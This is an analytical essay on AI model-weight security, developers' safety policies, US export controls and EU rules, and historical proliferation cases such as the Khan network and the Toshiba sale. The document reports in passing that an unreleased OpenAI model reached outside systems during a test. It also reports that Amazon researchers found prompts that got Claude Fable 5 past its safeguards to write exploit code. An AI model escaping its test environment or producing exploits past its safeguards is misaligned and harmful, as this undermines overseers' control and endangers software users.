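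In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that paused would fall behind while the least careful ones set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could greatly speed up AI research. But Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

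For models that speed up research, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It had started the projects by April 2026. These measures are useful, but a company could take all of them and still be well short of SL4.

OpenAI has published less that outsiders could check. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to ensure "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models that the EU's AI Act covers. The blog AI Lab Watch had earlier reviewed the security standard in OpenAI's main safety policy and found it so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether the company met it. The blog guessed that the standard amounted to SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind did name RAND's levels in its 2025 framework, from about SL2 up to about SL4, the latter for models that can do AI research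 almost without people. But it presented them as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the most systematic outside ratings, with seven reviewers grading nine companies on evidence up to June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The other five got a D or worse, with DeepSeek and Mistral failing. These grades cover how a company identifies, measures and manages all kinds of severe risk, so a company with strong security could still get a bad grade. The reviewers also found that the four highest-rated companies had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

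There seems to be no public inspection of any developer against RAND's security levels, so comparisons rely on developers' promises and opinions about those promises. AI Lab Watch says that a company couldn't easily prove its security level even if it wanted to. Publishing the details would help attackers, but without them rivals have good reason to suspect one another of neglecting security.

### What competition discourages

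The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure affects a firm competing for customers and trying to train better models quickly.

| Measure | Cost to research | Cost to sales | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure logins, updates, encrypted storage | Small | None, and business customers often ask for them | Encourages it |
| Fewer people with access, approval by two people | Waiting, and less freedom to experiment | None directly | Discourages it |
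| Fewer copies and sites | Harder to train across several sites | Fewer cloud partners and countries | Discourages it |
| Hardware enclaves | Some delay and extra engineering | Slower answers, but more privacy for customers | Mixed |
| Caps on outgoing data | Small for text, large for moving weights between sites | Small for text, large for video | Mixed |
| No outside connection | Very large | The firm can't sell access to the model | Strongly discourages it |

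RAND similarly found that, among SL4 and SL5 measures, its experts disagreed most about those they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Firms sometimes accept a delay after a scare. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI was trying to contain a model, but these controls also help prevent theft, and they slowed its research just as measures against theft would. A firm that didn't notice a theft wouldn't face the same pressure to pause.

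A network with no outside connection can't serve the public, so a firm can't both protect a model at SL5 and sell access to it. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once models can do most AI research themselves, because they think a developer will then earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. That may prove true of the very best model, but until then a developer that keeps its best model off the market gives up the income that would pay for the next one. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that applying the signed-code rule to everything would slow researchers down too much, so they let experiments run under looser rules outside the weight enclaves.

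AI Lab Watch argues that SL5 security will be worth the slowdown once models greatly speed up AI research. If a thief can immediately take such a model, its developer can't spend time on safety without the thief using the same model to overtake it. The blog did not think SL5 was needed yet, and it expected no company to adopt it alone, since doing so would make the company less competitive, except perhaps for American government contracts. A large government customer that insisted on SL5 could therefore persuade a developer to adopt it, at least for the models the customer wanted to buy.

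### Public money and shared standards

There is a case for spending public money on security because a firm bears only part of the losses when its security fails. In the earlier invented example, the spending that was best for everyone would leave the firm about $90m worse off but cut outsiders' expected loss by about $390m, so a government that covered the $90m would be getting good value.

A government could get the same protection without a subsidy by requiring firms to pay for it. The largest developers can afford it, and a subsidy would reward them for having underspent on security. Public money makes more sense for things that no single firm can buy or would want to develop alone. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments share classified information about threats, adapt their vetting of staff to AI companies and invest jointly with them in better protection. If ten firms each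 designed their own tamper-proof hardware for weights, they would repeat much of the same work, and each would have little reason to share the result.

A shared standard deals with competition more directly. If every leading developer had to get two people's approval before anyone touched the weights, the lost time would not put any of them behind the others. The standard would also give inspectors specific requirements to check. But it would not bind developers in countries that didn't adopt it, and small firms would find it far harder than large ones to pay for a guarded, shielded building. RAND adds that a very detailed standard can lead a firm to work through the list and overlook risks specific to its own systems.

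Some of the people making this case would profit from it. Staff of Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers, contributed to all three main documents. Its co-founder Dan Lahav worked on RAND's 2024 scale, when the company was called Pattern Labs. He, Gekker and Omer Nevo, another co-founder, helped write the 2026 priorities with RAND, and Thiergart and colleagues thank Gekker and Nevo for contributing to the SL5 standard. They also thank the heads of several other security companies, OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. OpenAI and Anthropic might welcome a standard that smaller rivals can't afford.

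Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could gain from the security-testing specifications and auditing rules they call for, that Lahav and Nevo own part of the company, and that its staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. RAND gave its independent reviewers this disclosure and asked them to look for signs that the method or recommendations favoured the company.

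The disclosure is a good reason to be more sceptical of the advice on testing and audits, which Irregular sells, than of measures such as giving fewer people access, which would earn it very little. Auditors would still be useful, because outsiders can check very little at present. A government could hire them so that their fees didn't depend on the companies they inspect, but it would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom already work for AI developers or for firms that sell to them.

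## Export controls, penalties and liability

A developer can have excellent security and still sell its technology to a buyer who will misuse it. Export control is the main US law against such sales. Officials designed it around goods that cross borders and have been trying since 2025 to fit AI models into it. The European Union instead requires developers of the largest models to secure those models, whoever their customers are.

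### How export control applies to information

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods, software and technology and require a licence to export them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has a code and a technical description, often with a numerical threshold. The reasons for listing an item determine which destinations it needs a licence for.

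The exporter also has to find out who will use the item and for what. Sales to some users need a licence even when anybody else could buy the item freely, as with the military university that Cadence supplied. Ignorance is a poor defence, because the regulations treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for, and expects the exporter to resolve any that appear before shipping.

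Export controls also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something, so an export can happen without any object being shipped. An engineer who emails a controlled design to Shanghai has exported it. US law also treats explaining the design to a Chinese colleague in California as a "deemed export" to China, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident. An AI developer that hires researchers from many countries could therefore need licences to share controlled technology with its own staff.

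Export controls exempt published information, and this protects scientific publishing. Little capability spreads through a paper whose readers still have to do the work themselves, but much more can spread when an AI developer publishes the whole product.

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list, under 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that the entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model had reached this threshold, which is roughly 27 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, by DeepSeek's figures. Exporting such weights to any country would require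 a licence, which BIS would normally refuse except for close allies. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips.

The rule (BIS, 2025) made security a condition of some transfers. A company based in an allied country could store covered weights in most other countries without a licence if the storage site met some of BIS's security guidelines. A developer that wanted to reach more customers from a foreign site would have had to pay for better protection first. BIS also told cloud companies that helped foreign customers train models whose weights were covered to ask whether the customer intended to export the trained model.

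Published weights were exempt, so a developer that needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in Brazil could publish them without one for anyone to download, including the Chinese military. The exemption also covered any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. This is sound reasoning, because restricting a model achieves little when people can download a better one, but it meant that one firm could lift the controls on other firms' weaker models by publishing a stronger one. BIS also judged a model's power by the number of operations used to train it, which is a poor measure, as the comparison of V3 with Llama shows.

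Firms were due to start complying with the Biden-era AI export rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained legally in place, although many reports, including Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), treated the announcement as its end. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found a year later that Commerce had only begun rescinding it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

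BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091 from the control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The only American export control written for model weights had been in the regulations for 22 months and was never enforced. BIS can still require a licence when it thinks an item might reach a dangerous user, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department extended that power much further than it had before.

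### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who used it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

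On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees, whereas the January 2025 rule had let developers share weights with permanent employees without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

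Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The company argued that by this standard no developer could release a new model, since none can stop every such technique.

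According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. All of them could, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted Anthropic's claim.

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Three days later Lutnick allowed listed American organisations to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

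Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, so the court never decided whether the letter was lawful.

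### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in an article on Mondaq. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

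Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the letter took several new positions. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, BIS had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor controlled technology. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

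Commerce had also never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A model counts as technology only if it is information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick named no such item. The military-intelligence ground is tied to particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians.

The government's best argument is that somebody who can get Mythos 5 to find the flaws in a power company's software may not need the weights. Reddie similarly writes that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the country. However, governments require licences in advance largely because they can't get an exported item back, whereas a provider can close an account. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for models that someone could use to do serious harm in a few sessions. That may describe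 Mythos 5, but it fits Fable 5 much less well if Anthropic's tests were right.

In November BIS made a similar claim about chips, in the same rule that rescinded the control on weights. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies based in China with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, each with the same rated computing power as an H100. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was not an export, and that the Remote Access Security Act still hadn't passed.

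BIS also said that much of this renting had been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly incredulous at that position, and its complaint has some merit because firms had planned around what BIS appeared to permit. BIS is accepting comments on its interim final rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

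### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whether or not anything crosses a border. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its preamble mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers.

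The word "adequate" is open to interpretation. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to stating which attackers their security should stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, much as the American rule did, and the security commitment ends if the developer publishes the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

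Signatories must also report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Companies otherwise have good reasons to keep quiet about a theft. The public may still not hear about a theft, but officials would learn of any that the company had noticed.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

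### What a firm stands to lose

American export penalties are large compared with most sales. For each wilful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1m and sentence individuals to up to 20 years in prison. For civil violations, which require no proof of intent, BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting.

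Suppose an illegal sale of $200m would earn a firm $50m in profit. A civil penalty of twice the sale would be $400m, so the firm should expect to lose money if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in eight. The threat of prison also matters because a fine falls on the company, as Cadence's did, while the salesperson who hid the customer's identity may already have collected the commission.

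Export penalties do much less for security. They punish a firm for making a transfer, and a firm whose weights a hacker copied normally hasn't made one. The EU's duty covers that case, though its effect depends heavily on when the fine would be imposed. In the earlier invented example, protecting the weights as well as the public would want costs the firm about $90m more than it would choose to spend. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6bn, the maximum EU fine would be about $138m. If inspectors had at least a two-in-three chance of finding the weakness, better security would cost less than risking that fine.

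If regulators fined the firm only after a leak, a $138m fine would have little effect, because leaks are rare even at the firm's preferred level of spending. In this example, the fine would have to be about $2bn to make the firm protect the weights fully. The Commission's power to demand documents and test models may therefore do more for security than the size of its fines.

Duties to check customers work by penalising ignorance. Under the November rule, an exporter has to obtain evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. WilmerHale says that if the data centre can't or won't supply this evidence, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) adds that exporters must keep the records. The checks also extend to whoever the data centre's customers are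 working for, because an American or Malaysian customer might be training a model for a Chinese company. Honest firms will have to do more paperwork and turn away some customers who merely value their privacy.

No comparable duty seems to apply to American companies that sell access to models. Anthropic chose to check some customers' identity documents, while competitors that asked for less could sign up customers faster. If Lutnick's letter had remained in force, Anthropic would have had to determine the nationality of every Fable 5 user, but its competitors would not have had to do the same for their models.

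Rewards for informants could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspections, because staff often know about a violation years before the government does. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed paying people who report export violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. A civil penalty the size of Cadence's $95m would bring a reward of $9.5m to $28.5m, far more than most salespeople could earn in commission. Some people would also report colleagues on weak evidence in the hope of a reward, so BIS would need enough investigators to assess the reports.

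In principle, victims could also sue the developer for negligence. A hospital attacked with the help of a stolen model would have to show which model the criminals had used, and probably that they couldn't have done as much damage with another one. It would also have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to a stranger attacked by someone else. Few victims could do all this, so lawsuits probably add little to what a firm expects to lose from a leak.

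### The critics' case

The most common complaint about export controls is that they cost American firms sales and help their foreign rivals. The consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and hand China a victory in developing and selling competing models. Nvidia had opposed the January 2025 rule, and when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it, the department also argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

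The June shutdown gives this argument some support, because customers who lost Fable 5 without warning could have switched to an open model such as Kimi K2.7, which no government could have turned off. There is no public count of how many did. The argument is strongest where foreign firms sell something equally good, because the control then costs exporters sales without keeping the capability from anyone. It is much weaker for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. A foreign customer had no equal substitute, and a foreign intelligence service would not have had one either.

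Another objection is that export control is the wrong tool for an online service. Reddie argues that it makes developers gatekeepers who must judge users' intentions, though the developers' commercial interests may not match the public's. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The June letter shut out a Canadian legal assistant. If Anthropic had been able to keep the service running for Americans, an American criminal could have remained a customer, as could a foreign one with a convincing American identity.

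OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government helping decide who gets access. He wrote that he had nothing against extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in choosing its own customers, but government selection also creates problems for other companies. A bank on the government's list can use a strong model to find and repair flaws in its systems weeks before a competitor that isn't on it, and officials could use such a list to reward companies they favour.

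Some critics think the government now has a licensing system without a law behind it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers can't design models to meet a standard they haven't seen, or check whether the government holds their rivals to it.

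An order aimed at one company also doesn't restrict competitors' models that can do the same things. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. Commerce never publicly explained its choice, which made the suspicion hard to rebut. The order might also discourage openness about flaws, because developers that have seen a product taken off the market after one outside report will be more hesitant to invite outsiders to test their next one.

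Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and set out in law. Because that position could cost the company money, its objection to the letter is more convincing than a complaint against all regulation would be.

The main advantage of a letter is speed. Lutnick's letter took effect in one evening, whereas BIS took 18 months to replace the January 2025 rule after it stopped enforcing that rule. If Amazon's researchers had found a way past all of Fable 5's safeguards, a wait of several months would have been dangerous. Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which BIS would use a temporary category on the control list and publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then face the same rule and know about it in advance. But BIS would have to find a better threshold than the number of training operations, and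 a threshold based on what a model can do would require someone to test each model before its release.

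## How commercial leakage differs from state-led proliferation

Governments set up much of the export control system to stop other governments from getting nuclear weapons. Whether such controls also suit firms depends partly on why governments and firms let dangerous technology spread. Firms usually do so for money. The best evidence on governments' motives comes from half a century of nuclear trade, which political scientists have studied in far more detail than anyone has yet studied AI.

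### Why governments supplied nuclear technology

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied sensitive nuclear assistance (weapons-grade material, bomb designs, and plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel) from 1951 to 2000. He found that a supplier's strategic position mattered most and that the data did not support economic explanations.

Kroenig (2010) reasoned, in a talk also called *Exporting the Bomb*, that the spread of nuclear weapons harms powerful states more than weak ones. A country that could invade its neighbour loses that option once the neighbour has a bomb. Its threats become less credible, and its promises to protect allies are worth less. A country too weak to invade loses none of this, and may gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival. A government should therefore be more willing to help a country that shares its enemy, and less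 willing if it could invade that country or relies on a superpower for protection.

Between 1959 and 1965, France, which was worried about Egyptian meddling in Algeria, helped Israel build a plutonium plant, according to a summary of a discussion at Carnegie, an American think tank. China later gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs to counterbalance India.

Civilian nuclear help, such as reactors, fuel and training, is much more common. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral thesis, analysed more than 2,000 civilian agreements. A military alliance roughly doubled the chance that two countries would sign one in a given year, from 0.34% to 0.67%. But the chance also rose, to 0.52%, when the recipient was trying to build nuclear weapons, and fell slightly when the recipient had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

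Economic conditions also mattered. The recipient's existing nuclear resources had the largest single effect in the thesis, with the chance of an agreement rising from 0.09% at fairly low levels to 0.48% at fairly high levels. Suppliers looking for allies or customers would both tend to favour a country with a working nuclear industry, so these figures don't cleanly distinguish strategic from commercial motives.

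Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* found that even civilian help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. Of these studies, Fuhrmann's *Exporting Mass Destruction* (2008) is the closest to AI. It used American licences for dual-use exports to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. Democracies received more, but seeking weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily reduce a country's access.

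### Competition between suppliers

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) gives commerce a much larger role. She argues that suppliers want market share and that a buyer with several suppliers can play them off against one another to get a lower price, a better product and, most importantly, looser conditions on its use. A supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Great powers can stop this by organising a cartel whose members all refuse to sell certain items and impose the same safeguards on the rest.

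This cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union began working together to create in 1975. Seven countries had acquired nuclear weapons by 1974. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up. The rate of acquisition fell from about 2.3 countries a decade to 1.3 and then 0.4. The timing fits Gheorghe's theory, but ten countries are a small sample, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, may account for some of the decline.

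Less competition among suppliers isn't always safer. Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, compared three sets of nuclear exports from the 1960s and 1970s. When Canada and the United States competed hard for India's business, both softened their conditions. The Soviet Union faced almost no competition in North Korea, but it paid little attention to the risk because the market was trivial and it trusted its political influence. The strictest conditions came in South Korea, where the United States and Canada competed moderately and the United States persuaded Canada to agree on common terms. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the Soviet example suggests that a monopolist may neglect the risk.

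These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig asks which governments hand over the most dangerous items, while Gheorghe asks what makes governments sell more freely and on looser terms. A government could choose a customer for strategic reasons and still drop an inspection clause to win the contract. Kroenig's own results also allow some room for a financial motive. According to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a note from the training programme that supported the research, states do sometimes give sensitive help for economic gain, but not when it undermines their own security. If so, governments behave a little like the invented firm that accepted a $50m deal because other people would bear most of the risk.

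All these studies treat countries as the suppliers. Gheorghe defends this by arguing that firms need their government's approval to export nuclear technology. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), reviewing the book that grew out of Kroenig's research, objects that a sum too small to interest a state may be very tempting to an individual. Comparing national incomes won't reveal that individual motive.

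Private deals are harder to count because the people involved hide them. Starks's *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* builds a dataset of illegal technology transfers from export violation cases that governments have published. It is probably the best available source, though it omits undetected deals. Individual cases give a better idea of how private gain works.

### The Khan network

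Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to the Dutch centrifuge programme. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Khan stole the technology for Pakistan, built a network of foreign suppliers to equip its weapons programme, and then used the network to sell to other countries.

According to Carnegie's summary, Khan offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges in 1987, but Iran bought only a few. An associate tried to sell designs to South Africa in 1989, but the government thought the price was too high. North Korea got designs, parts and complete machines. In the 1990s Khan sold Libya a plant of 6,000 centrifuges, a workshop for making more, and a design for a nuclear weapon. Most estimates put Libya's payment at around $100m.

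Most of the companies that made the parts didn't know what they were for, according to David Albright, a nuclear weapons expert who spoke at the Carnegie event. A Malaysian engineering firm, for example, made centrifuge components under a contract worth a few million dollars and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Such firms had little reason to question orders that were paid for on time. The members of the network who understood the business mostly wanted profit.

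American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network by 2003. That October the authorities diverted the Libya-bound ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December, before it had a working plant. Other customers kept what they had bought, and Iran's first generation of centrifuges is based on the Pakistani design. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Albright thought few participants received much punishment.

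Nobody has settled how far the Pakistani state was involved. The government denies authorising the sales. A former army chief said that Pakistan had wanted to constrain American power by helping America's enemies, which fits Kroenig's logic. Khan's own explanations varied. Albright concluded that the transfers to North Korea had some support from above, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. This reading seems the most plausible, and it implies that a single network, using the same suppliers and designs, was partly an instrument of state policy and partly a private business. Kroenig's research treats the network's transfers as Pakistani assistance, so some of what looks like state strategy in the data may have been Khan's private business.

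### Toshiba, Kongsberg and Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, broke those controls by selling a Soviet state trading agency four very large milling machines, followed by smaller ones. The large machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which let a shipyard shape large propellers much more accurately. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The main order cost about $17m, according to published accounts.

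A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter, and the US Navy depended on hearing Soviet submarines before they heard its own. Washington's estimates of the cost of regaining that advantage ranged from about $1bn to tens of billions, and even the lowest is nearly 60 times the price of the machines. All of these estimates are doubtful, because the machines almost certainly helped the Soviet Union but nobody knows by how much. Some Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the machines were in use, and John Walker, an American naval officer, had been selling the Soviet Union secrets about submarine tracking for years. Companies in other Western countries had probably sold it similar equipment.

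Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model. The deception came out after Hitori Kumagai, an employee at a trading company that had helped arrange the sale, fell out with his employer and wrote to CoCom in late 1985. Toshiba Machine denied everything when Japanese officials asked, and they accepted the denial until the United States pressed them with further evidence.

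A Tokyo court eventually fined Toshiba Machine 2m yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its employees suspended sentences. The consequences outside court were far more severe. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned in 1987, and Japan raised the maximum prison term for such offences. In 1988 Congress barred the US government from buying Toshiba's products for three years and banned imports from the subsidiary. A $16,000 fine on a $17m sale would not have deterred exporters, but the prospect of losing American customers probably made others much more careful.

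Norway, a member of NATO and CoCom, had strong strategic reasons to keep Soviet submarines noisy. Its government owned Kongsberg at the time, but the company sold the controls anyway. State ownership alone therefore doesn't make a transfer state-led.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, writes exploits, programs that use unknown flaws in software to break into devices. It sells them only to the US government and a few allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who became its general manager in October 2024, stole at least eight of these tools or parts of them over three years. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

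The contracts were worth up to $4m, of which Williams received $1.3m, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His first sale was for about $240,000, and a December 2023 contract promised $2m for a single tool. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the broker agreed to pay more if a tool kept working, since an exploit usually fails once the software's maker fixes the flaw. In one case Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, much as a legitimate supplier would.

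Prosecutors said he earned over $2.25m from his job during the same period and wanted the extra money for a better lifestyle. His family and lawyer said he was depressed and had money troubles, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

Trenchant learned from the FBI in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools. It then had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The company fired one of his subordinates, who says he stole nothing, and Williams let him take the blame. In June 2025, Williams signed a contract to sell another tool for $500,000, even though he knew about the FBI's investigation. He confessed that August when agents showed him their evidence. He had copied the files to a portable drive from a network with no outside connection, without setting off an alarm.

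In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35m, close to the figure Williams had given the FBI for just two of the tools. The court later set his total restitution at $11.3m. These sums don't measure the harm to people whose phones or computers the tools might open, which prosecutors said could include millions of devices. The US Treasury said the broker resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams also found that a South Korean broker had code he had sold, and he kept selling.

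The case involved private gain, but it isn't clearly commercial leakage, because Trenchant lost money and had paid for a separate network. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. Still, requiring two people to approve every copy might have stopped the executive, and would have caused Trenchant little more than some inconvenience.

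### How the two kinds of spread compare

| | Commercial leakage | State-led proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A manager, salesperson or careless employer | Political or military leaders, or a faction of them |
| Main motive | Revenue, market share or lower costs | Weakening a rival or strengthening a partner |
| Choice of recipient | Whoever pays, or anyone at all if the firm publishes | A chosen partner, often one with the same enemy |
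| Secrecy | If unlawful, the seller hides it from its own government | The government hides it from other governments |
| What deters it | Prison, fines, loss of customers | Sanctions, loss of a protector, fear of creating a new threat |
| What remedies it | Licences, customer checks, better security, liability | Diplomacy, agreements between suppliers, security guarantees |

People can usually report a seller of technology to an authority with power over it. Kumagai could write to CoCom, and the FBI could arrest Williams. An official who objects to a secret state programme may have nobody at home to complain to. Illegal commercial leakage is therefore easier to punish, and often to detect, than state-led proliferation. But much commercial leakage is legal, and neither Nvidia's help to DeepSeek nor Meta's publication of Llama 2 needed to be concealed.

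Fines deter a firm by making a sale unprofitable, but a government that wants to constrain a rival will accept a large financial loss. Other governments have to threaten it with something else, and they are often unwilling to carry out the threat. According to Carnegie's summary, promises to hold suppliers accountable lack credibility partly because the suppliers often have nuclear weapons themselves. Threats can work on weaker states. The United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network did much of its trading, adopted its first export controls after the United States threatened to require licences for many more of its purchases.

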